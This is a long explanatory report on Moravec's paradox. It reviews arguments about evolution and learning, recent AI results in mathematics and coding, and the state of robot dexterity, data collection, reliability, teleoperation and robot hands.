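*On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) also gives 750 megabytes for the genome. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low by nearly half, but the mistake hardly matters because, at one byte per synapse, the brain still holds about 130,000 times as much information as the genome, rather than 250,000 times. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the information needed to specify the brain's connections at up to 10^15 bits, which gives a similar ratio.

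However, a genome can specify connections without listing each one. A rule such as "cells of type A connect to cells of type B with probability 0.1" takes up little space and can govern millions of synapses. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass applied artificial evolution only to such probabilities and produced networks with an innate ability to control movement. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network generated the connections of a larger one. On two simple tasks, these connections worked as well as directly trained ones and were more robust to noise.

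The genome argument therefore rules out inheriting trillions of arbitrary weights, but not inheriting useful skills. Some animals have abilities before they have learned anything. If evolution mostly produced a better way to learn, engineers who discovered an equally good method could match many old skills at once. If it built in many separate skills, engineers may have to recreate them one by one.

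### Erdil's forecasts after two years

In his December 2024 essay, Erdil predicted the order in which work would be automated, but not the dates. He placed mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no manual skill, and the parts of senior management that can be done remotely early in that order. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later.

Recent results in mathematics support his argument more strongly than it required. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*,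 although the other half of the Yang-Mills prize problem remains open.

Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* says it is widely considered the most important unsolved problem in the subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed the proof the next day with several independent checking programs.

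Mathematicians still have reservations. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier-Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably sound. These problems concern how well people can follow the results, so they do little to weaken Erdil's forecast that machines would take over the reasoning in mathematics. But he made the same forecast for scientific research in general, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code.

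In software, Erdil was right about the direction. *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people were already using AI for about 75% of programmers' tasks, the highest share of any occupation. But AI models aren't yet reliable on hard problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 changes to large, unfamiliar programs, each change described in a short note by an experienced engineer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five attempts. The team chose tasks that were hard for current models, so they would score higher on everyday work.

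Writing code is also only part of the job. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe it as the middle of a sandwich, between deciding what to build and delivering it. They argue that better models won't be enough to automate the outer layers. Their argument counts against a stronger claim than Erdil's, since he had allowed for partial automation.

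Robots haven't taken over plumbing, car repair or surgery. That fits the forecast, but it would also fit a prediction that nothing would change in two years. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) applied Erdil's theory to 19,000 work tasks and found that management, science and engineering were the most exposed to automation, while maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed. This isn't independent support for the theory, because three AI models rated the tasks on criteria taken from it. Schaal also acknowledges that examples in the models' instructions may have influenced the ratings.

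### Is the pattern real?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in early 2026, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would compare how difficult a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. He thinks researchers see a reversal because they talk only about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the other way round, and leave out those that are easy for both or hard for both.

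| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | measuring an image's brightness, noughts and crosses | playing football |
| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve problems like those in the top left every day without anyone noticing, and few serious researchers work on those in the bottom right. If one ignores both groups, the remaining problems will show a reversal whether or not brains are optimised for the tasks machines find hardest.

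*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The researchers gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five kinds, and measured difficulty by response time for people and by the amount of reasoning text for models. Among puzzles of the same kind, those that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When the researchers pooled all five kinds, the correlations became negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people. With only five kinds of puzzle, replacing one or two might make the pooled correlations positive.

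Other comparisons mostly find modest agreement between people and machines on which tasks are hard. In *HUME* (2025), human and model scores on 19 text tasks correlated at 0.52. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found a correlation of 0.38 for judging physical events in videos. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents. So it is not a general rule that tasks hard for people are easy for machines.

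The exceptions are more favourable to Moravec. Only 11.1% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that people found easy were also easy for agents, mainly because of the perception and interaction they required. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six tests and found that models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mentally rotating objects. As one reader replied to AI as Normal Technology, nobody meant the paradox to cover every task. But all these tests took place on screens, so none compared physical skills, where Moravec's claim matters most.

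Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains, where the rules are complete, but fail in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on much older abilities and is perhaps inseparable from them. On this view, reasoning was only ever easy for machines in domains where somebody had written down all the rules.

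The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with his belief that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. However, theorem proving in Lean is about as closed a domain as exists. Law and medicine are better tests of his view, and AI success in them would be strong evidence against it.

### What happened to computer vision

Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. In about 2012, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) made programs much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers already had most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, and that the main thing missing was the use of GPUs. Anyone who had relied on the paradox to predict that vision would stay hard would have been surprised, and he thinks people who expect robotics to stay hard could be too.

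Moravec never treated his paradox as a permanent barrier. He expected perception to require a great deal of computing power, and he expected machines to manage it once they had that power. GPUs supplied it, and object recognition improved soon afterwards. This supports his account of why vision was hard, and it also shows that machines can improve suddenly at a task that has been hard for decades.

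Machines have since become good at some visual tasks, such as naming objects, but not at others. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on 388 questions about fine visual differences, tracking, spatial perception and simple patterns. The models were consistently weak at things that children aged 3 to 12 can do. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) tested 230 models and found that larger ones were better at high-level reasoning but little better, or even worse, at most of the basic abilities that children develop early. Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. The results fit the evolutionary account well, because they suggest that naming objects was easier than other parts of vision.

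### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that machines lack data. The internet is full of text and code, but it holds few records of what hands feel and do. Erdil already includes data in his account, so the question is whether evolution explains anything more. Basic vision helps test this because it evolved long ago and machines have an enormous supply of pictures and video to learn from. If models trained on all that still see worse than children, a shortage of data can't be the whole reason. A cleaner test would give a robot as much computing power as a brain and as much practice at handling objects as a person gets by adulthood. If the robot became as skilled as a person, data had been the obstacle, but if it were still clumsy, the brain must have a better way to learn or a better starting point.

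Feedback from the physical world is also slow. OpenAI's model for the Navier-Stokes problem ran as about 10,000 cooperating agents and reached a proof in under four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. A robot practising with real objects has to wait to see the result of each movement. An accurate simulator that ran much faster than real time would remove this delay. Robots trained in one should soon match people in real kitchens if slow feedback is the problem, but should still need far more practice than a person if the problem is that evolution prepared human brains for these tasks. Managing a company would also help test the two explanations, because it is a new skill in evolutionary terms but the results of a decision may take years to appear. Erdil expects AI to help with it early, whereas that help should come late if slow feedback is the problem.

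The ease of checking answers probably explains machines' recent successes in mathematics and coding better than evolution does. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad step in a proof without a person reading it, and tests do much the same for code, though less completely. This lets a model make a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Narayanan notes that no such check exists for legal arguments, so a model can't write millions of them and get immediate feedback on which are good. Law is as new to the brain as mathematics, so if evolution explains what machines find hard, they should master both at about the same time. If law takes much longer, despite plenty of legal text to learn from, that would favour the explanation based on checking. However, checking can't explain how chatbots came to write fluent prose, because they learned it by predicting text, and no program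 can certify that a paragraph is good.

The consequences of failure also differ, since a failed proof wastes some electricity while a failed operation can kill someone. This risk could keep machines out of a job even after they had learned to do it, so it affects when people will use them more than what they can do. Comparing physical tasks with different stakes would show how much the risk explains. A badly folded shirt does no harm, so if risk were the main obstacle, robots should have taken over laundry long before anyone considered letting them perform surgery. The evolutionary account gives no reason to expect laundry to be much easier than surgery, because both depend on the same ancient skills of eye and hand.

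## How well do robots do physical work, and why do they learn it slowly?

Robots can now outrun the fastest people, but they are slow and unreliable at most work with their hands. Much of the difference comes from how they learn. A robot can practise running in a computer simulation, but it needs more than a hundred human demonstrations to learn to turn a sock inside out.

### Faster than Usain Bolt

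Robots have quickly got better at moving, as results from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing show. In 2025 the winner of the 100 metres took 21.50 seconds, according to Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025). In August 2026 a Tiangong Ultra robot ran the distance in 8.86 seconds, and the next day another of the same model won the final in 8.64, according to the Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. A Tiangong Ultra also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026).

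The robots were much worse at stopping. Several sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff carried almost all the runners away on stretchers. Obstacles also slowed the robots. The winner of a 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11 seconds, according to Global Times' *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. That was more than six times as long as the winner on the flat took.

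Engineers can use a physics simulator, a program that calculates how the robot's body and the ground push on each other, to train a robot to run. The simulated robot tries a movement, gets a score for staying upright and moving forward, and adjusts. According to Hindustan Times, a computer can simulate a huge number of attempts in seconds, while a real robot has to make each one in real time.

What a robot learns in simulation carries over to the real world only if the simulation is accurate, and running is easier to simulate accurately than handling objects. Engineers know the size and weight of the robot's own parts, and "the floor doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado of the robotics company Bracket Bot told Understanding AI (2026). A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a robot picks them up, and no simple model covers all three. Walking also tolerates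 larger errors. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Jim Fan, director of robotics at Nvidia, calls the drawback of this training the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has practised a routine in simulation performs it like a blindfolded gymnast, which looks impressive until the robot encounters a kerb, a wall or a small child that wasn't in the simulation. Dancing robots are therefore weak evidence that robots will soon be useful in a kitchen.

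Some robots react to what they see. At the 2026 games, 12 teams played table tennis using identical robots with no remote control, after less than three months to train. Each robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path and swing. Reacting this way is an advance on repeating a memorised routine, though a ball's flight is much easier to predict than the movement of a wet cloth.

### Fifteen household tasks

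In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympics", 15 tasks that he thought would require advances in robotics. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. He expected it to take a year to 18 months for robots to do the hardest ones. About three and a half months later, the startup Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots had done ten of the 15 tasks.

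| Group | Tasks the robots completed |
|---|---|
| Doors | going through a self-closing door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | turning a sock inside out, folding an inside-out T-shirt |
| Tools | using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, cleaning a window |
| Fingertips | picking up mock dog mess with a bag |
| Wet cleaning | washing a greasy pan, cleaning peanut butter off the fingers, wiping a counter |

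A robot also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count it because the robot broke the rules by using a metal tool. That probably explains why some reports give the total as 11. Another task, hanging up a dress shirt, was impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the robot can start again, a finished job takes about 8 to 19 times as long as it would for a person. Physical Intelligence says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate, and most of the work was collecting data.

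To teach the robot to turn a sock inside out, the company recorded 176 successful examples, which took about eight hours. Most of the other tasks took less than nine hours of data. These totals exclude the robot data the model had already learned from. A standard model of images and text, trained on the same examples without that earlier data, failed every task and got only 9% of the way through on average. Experience with other tasks was therefore essential, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a general-purpose robot.

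Holson published a harder set of tasks in January 2026. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he asks for robots that can catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, make a bed, put on a duvet cover and take out the trash. A robot may take ten times as long as a person, which gives it 46 minutes for the duvet cover. Some tasks from the first set were also still unsolved, including peeling an orange without a tool.

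The week after the August games, Understanding AI reported that it knew of no announced solution to any task in the harder set. Robots made hotel beds at the games, but Holson's version of the task requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows, all filmed in one uncut video. Robots at the games also struggled with practical tasks, including hammering, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

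### How a robot model learns

Physical Intelligence starts with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Such a model can recognise a sock and, to some extent, interpret the phrase "inside out". The company then adds a smaller network that produces movements. Its April 2026 model, π0.7, combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert", according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The combined system, called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of the robot's arms and grippers.

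The model learns movements from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Training adjusts the model until it produces roughly the same movements as the person when it receives the same images and instruction. The company first trains it on recordings of many tasks, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on recordings of one task, such as the 176 sock examples.

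Getting a robot to succeed half the time through imitation alone isn't hard, but making it reliable that way is very hard. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that the model's small mistakes lead to larger ones. Suppose the gripper grabs a sock slightly too far to the left. The sock then hangs in a way that rarely appears in the recordings the model learned from, because the person who made them seldom gripped it there. With few examples to imitate, the model is likely to make a worse mistake next.

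When a robot goes wrong, a person can take over and show it how to recover. These corrections are especially useful because they cover the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. But the person has to spot each mistake in time and correct it well, so the robot also needs to practise alone.

In this last stage, called reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task many times and learns from the results. It is hard to work out which movement caused a success or failure. If a robot can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine, the mistake may have been picking it up at the wrong angle much earlier.

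The company therefore trains a second model to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose that before the robot grasps the holder, this model predicts 60 more steps, and just afterwards it predicts 80. The grasp set the task back, so the system labels it bad. If the prediction had fallen to 40, the system would have labeled it good. The robot model trains on both kinds of movement with their labels, and when the robot is working, the system instructs the model to produce good movements.

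Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and the company reports success rates above 90%. One robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Others folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These are the company's own results for three tasks that it trained the model on separately, so they show only that robots can become reliable at a complicated task after a lot of preparation for it.

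### Why there is so little data

Language models could learn from text that already existed, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. No comparable supply of robot actions exists, so Physical Intelligence has had to create its own data, as co-founder Karol Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg explain in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. People don't post instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, and most couldn't describe the movement if they tried.

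Collecting the data is slow because somebody has to carry out each movement. The Chinese company AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory", where people control robots remotely in mock workplaces, including a whole convenience store. Asimov, a startup in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to pay their entire salary.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements. A person awake for 16 hours a day would take about 17 years to live through that many. The model succeeded in only 57.4% of attempts on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, but that beat the previous best by 10.8 percentage points.

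This is some evidence that robots need more than extra hours of practice. A teenager with the same number of waking hours can do most household chores. But the comparison is imperfect, because a person also feels what her hands are doing and chooses what to try next, while much of the robot's data may repeat the same few tasks. Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox mainly to a shortage of data. The results so far fit that view only if the variety and quality of the data matter as well as the amount.

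### Why 99% isn't enough

Even a small failure rate matters when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. With 20 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99^20, or 82%.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
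| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

By the same formula, a robot that completes half its 20-step tasks gets about 97% of the steps right, so a robot can do quite well at each step and still often fail the whole task. For long jobs, even 99% per step is far too low. A four-hour job with one step every 30 seconds has 480 steps, and a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish it without a failure less than once in a hundred attempts. To finish nine times in ten, it would have to fail no more than about once in 4,600 steps.

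The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that notices its failures and tries again. If a second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, each step fails only once in 10,000, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises to 99.8%. Retrying only helps if the mistake can be undone, so a robot can recover from dropping a sock but not from breaking an egg. The formula overestimates the success rate when one poor movement makes the next one harder, as often happens with models that learn by imitation.

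In *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, models often got the early steps right and then failed at the final ones, which needed more precision. The benchmark scores partial progress as well as success. One model, DreamZero, completed 4.85% of its tasks under familiar conditions but scored 34.21 out of 100 for progress.

Long jobs also require memory. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of what it has done by summarising its observations as text. The two tasks that Holson calls "long horizon", cooking an egg and taking out the trash, take a person less than five minutes, while rebuilding an engine or assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours.

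Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, isn't worried about this. He thinks robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and he expects general AI companies to work out how to plan longer ones. That division of labour may not work well, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. For example, a carpenter who finds that a wall isn't straight has to rethink where the cabinets go.

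### New objects and new homes

Most robots that do useful work operate in places that people have arranged for them. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. It took about 40 seconds per item, or 90 an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast, but the company had to retrain the robot for every new product.

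Other systems do better. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain compared the evidence for a range of tasks, and the table gives some of their results.

| Task | Success | Speed compared with a person | Evidence on new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | over 99% | close to equal | thousands of kinds of item, controlled building |
| Folding towels and napkins, DYNA | about 99% | 60% | several new locations, uniform items |
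| Sorting packages, Figure | 95% | about a quarter | none |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, Physical Intelligence | 95% | about a fifth for simple items | 50 new items in a new home |
| Folding jeans, Physical Intelligence | 75% | a tenth or less | none given for jeans alone |
| Threading shoelaces, ByteDance | 83% | about a fifth | none |

Many of these figures come from the companies themselves, but the pattern is still fairly clear. Robots succeed most often when the movements are simple, the objects are similar or the building is designed around the robot. Rivière and Denain consider transferring skills to new settings a bigger obstacle than speed. A robot that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 3.5 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so it can take 3.5 times as long over each task and still do as much.

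A robot that has learned to turn a sock inside out may fail with a different sock, table or lighting, Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times more data. Three such steps would raise the data needed for a single task from eight hours to 8,000, or four years of full-time work by one person. Pre-training on other tasks should reduce this, but nobody knows by how much.

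*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models usually cope better with new lighting and backgrounds than with a new camera position or new starting positions for the robot and objects. A claim that a model "generalises" therefore means little without a description of what changed. In *WLA³* (2026), a new model succeeded in 81.9% of tests on a real robot when the researchers changed the lighting, the background or the position of objects, compared with 66.2% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. Both had trained on examples of the same six tasks, so the results show how well they handled changes to familiar tasks, which is much easier than learning new ones.

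Physical Intelligence has stronger evidence of transfer. Its π0.7 model succeeded 80% of the time at folding T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. According to the company, experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempt with that robot.

Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in putting a sweet potato in an air fryer 5% of the time by itself and 95% of the time with human guidance. The company had found only two episodes in its own training data in which a robot closed an air fryer. But The Decoder noticed that the model had also trained on outside recordings of a very similar task, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence concedes that its dataset is too large and varied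 to be certain which tasks are new.

The company's models still need some human help in workplaces. The company reported in February 2026 that a robot at a laundry, Sea Breeze Cleaners, ran autonomously 92% of the time, and that another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At 92%, a person has to control the robot for about five minutes in every hour. One worker could perhaps supervise several such robots but couldn't leave them unattended.

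### Could robots start learning faster?

Optimists expect better simulations to remove much of the need for real practice. A world model, a network that generates an interactive video of a scene, can serve as a simulation where a robot tries things without an engineer programming how every object behaves. Wayve and Waymo already use world models to prepare self-driving cars for strange situations. But these models work poorly on anything too different from their training data, so people still have to record how real objects behave.

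Robots could collect those recordings themselves. One robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains videos. If each worked ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours daily, as much as Xiaomi's whole dataset. This is probably the best reason to expect faster progress. The data would also include the failures and unusual situations that robots encounter in real homes. But customers would have to want 10,000 robots before the robots had learned to do much, unless people operated them remotely at first.

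General language models may help too. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, which wasn't designed to control robots, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, argues that such models can already combine simple actions into complex tasks, so robots only need to learn to do those actions reliably. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. The painting is weak evidence for that forecast, because a canvas stays still and a misplaced brushstroke rarely ruins a picture.

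Independent tests are less encouraging. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five robot models on tasks that need common sense about objects, such as picking up something partly hidden, without training them on those tasks first. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. The five included DreamZero, which uses a form of world model, and three older models from Physical Intelligence. Models with quite different designs tended to fail in the same ways, so a new design alone may not fix the problem.

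*X2Real* also tested DreamZero, π0.5 and a model made by *X2Real*'s own developers. That last model's success rate fell from 53.9% under familiar conditions to 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. Neither benchmark tested π0.7, which may do better. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) offers a way to compare models on real robots without relying on the models' developers. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran more than 600 side-by-side trials of seven models. The trials were meant to rank the models, and a ranking doesn't show how close the best one comes to a person.

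The robot games included a test of practical work. Before the races, robots at a Beijing fire station had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, shut three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed on the first day finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise objects. The Tiangong team, whose robot belongs to the same family as the record-breaking sprinter, completed only one of the three tasks.

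Household contests at China's robot games included tidying a living room, folding clothes and hanging up laundry, with a parcel delivery as an interruption. According to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026), if a person intervened, the judges counted the whole run as remote-controlled and gave it half weight in the scoring. Scores from such events are therefore more informative than a promotional video, which may show one success out of a hundred attempts.

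In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other companies. Customers upload data from their own robots and use it to fine-tune a model for their tasks, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The company says this takes less data than before, but a customer still can't switch on a robot and tell it what to do.

Holson used to say useful home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thinks they are at least six. He remains cautious because a successful demonstration can come long before a product. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

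## What limits a robot's body: hands, batteries or onboard computers?

Researchers can test whether poor software is a robot's only problem by having a person control it remotely. In most published comparisons, the teleoperated robot finishes the job but takes several times as long as a person using bare hands. Because a person is making the decisions, the delay must come from the robot's body, its controls or both.

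### A person at the controls

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bare hands with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms on ten tabletop tasks, with 40 attempts at each. In their own system, the operator moves small copies of the robot's arms, which push back when a trained network predicts a failure. The slowest alternative used virtual-reality (VR) controls. The table shows average times for half the tasks.

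| Task | Bare hands | Their system | VR controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a spoon | 19 s | 174 s | 328 s |
| Folding a towel | 22 s | 157 s | 234 s |
| Handing over a cup | 8 s | 60 s | 98 s |
| Uncapping a pen | 7 s | 31 s | 52 s |
| Scooping soybeans | 12 s | 44 s | 70 s |

Across all ten tasks, operators took 3.7 to 9.2 times as long with the system as with their bare hands, and 5.8 to 17 times as long with VR. They succeeded in 98.5% of attempts with the system, 77% with VR and 99% by hand.

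Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid robot on a working building site in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*. Carrying a tool about 4 metres to a bin took the teleoperated robot 72 seconds and a person 4 seconds. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller took the robot 149 seconds and a person 47, and the robot failed one attempt in five, mostly because it had a poor grip on the roller. Only two people operated the robot, so the exact ratios mean little.

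The controls account for part of the delay. Tasks took 1.3 to 2.4 times as long with VR controls as with Zhou and colleagues' own system. In *DexDirect* (2026), people finished tasks 1.8 to 4.8 times faster when guiding the robot's arm by hand than when using a remote interface. Operators also work faster when they can feel the forces on the robot. In *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026), they flipped boxes at 71% of human speed with this feedback and at about 22% without it.

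*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) tested a robot's hand separately from the rest of the system by having people hold its two-fingered gripper and use it like a tool. They arranged cups at 48% of their bare-handed speed and tossed objects at 64%. When people controlled the robot remotely, they arranged cups less than a third as fast as with the handheld gripper and made no successful tosses in 15 minutes. So the gripper slowed people by up to about half, and the arm and remote link slowed them much more.

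Better grippers reduce the loss. Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI*, built one whose jaws follow the user's thumb and fingers. People worked 1.4 to 4.2 times faster with it than with the older gripper and picked up the smallest nuts about three times as often.

Software doesn't need the headset or copy of the arm that a remote operator uses, so good software could drive the same robot faster. Teleoperation therefore gives a lower bound on what a robot's body can do. Success rates may be more informative than times. Zhou and colleagues' operators succeeded 77% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the controls, while Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of their attempts at household tasks. The tasks were different, but the gap suggests that software is a large part of why robots are unreliable. Physical Intelligence's robots also took four to ten times as long as a person,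 much like teleoperated robots, as expected given that they learned by copying teleoperators.

Fine finger work is harder, even with a person in control. In *Smooth Operator* (2026), people wearing sensor gloves controlled a robot hand in tasks that required complex finger coordination, and the best control method scored 54%. In *DexEXO* (2026), people could cut with scissors using a device worn on their hands, but not using camera-based teleoperation, which lacked precision, quick response and force feedback. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) likewise found that people did better when the robot hand was attached to them than when it was across the room, so some of the difficulty comes from controlling the hand remotely.

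Slow movements can be an advantage in delicate work. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), an eye-surgery task took 111 seconds by teleoperation and 37 seconds by hand, but the teleoperated instrument travelled 63 millimetres instead of 79 and tilted through less than half the range of angles.

### Joints, force and touch

How robot hands compare with human hands depends on what is measured. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity, while Newman writes that none comes close to the human hand's full combination of abilities.

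Robot hands have caught up with human hands in number of joints. A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend or turn. Pei (2026) reports in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* that leading commercial hands now have 20 to 22 degrees of freedom that motors control independently. Newman puts the highest total at 27. Makers count differently, and one common hand has 12 degrees of freedom but only six that its motors can control independently.

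Adding more joints to robot hands may not help much. Xiaomi compared hands on 1,827 factory procedures and found that those with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom gripped objects stably 15% to 38% more often than simpler ones. Going beyond 23 brought little gain. Xiaomi makes such a hand, so this isn't independent evidence. Even cheap hands can now form all 33 grips in a standard classification, but forming a grip is much easier than using it to thread a needle.

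Robot fingers can also be strong. One research hand pushes with 34 newtons at the fingertip, enough to hold up 3.5 kilograms. Combining strength with the other qualities a hand needs is difficult. Motors inside the fingers are easy to control, but they get hot and limit the force the fingers can apply. Motors in the forearm can pull on tendons, which keeps the hand light. But the tendons rub and slacken, so the computer has to estimate where each finger is.

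Robots are furthest behind humans in touch. Human hands have about 17,000 touch sensors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. MIDAS, a recent research hand that Pei describes, has 283 in total. Some companies have fitted thousands into a single fingertip, but Newman reports that none of these sensors withstand heavy use. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

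Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train robots on videos of people's hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Brooks argued that this would not teach robots dexterity, because videos don't record touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, though she could still see and could feel the rest of her hand.

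He also argues that researchers don't know what data to record for touch. Neural networks learned to handle speech, pictures and text from signals that people already knew how to record, store and send in a form that keeps the important information. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, but nobody has done the same for touch.

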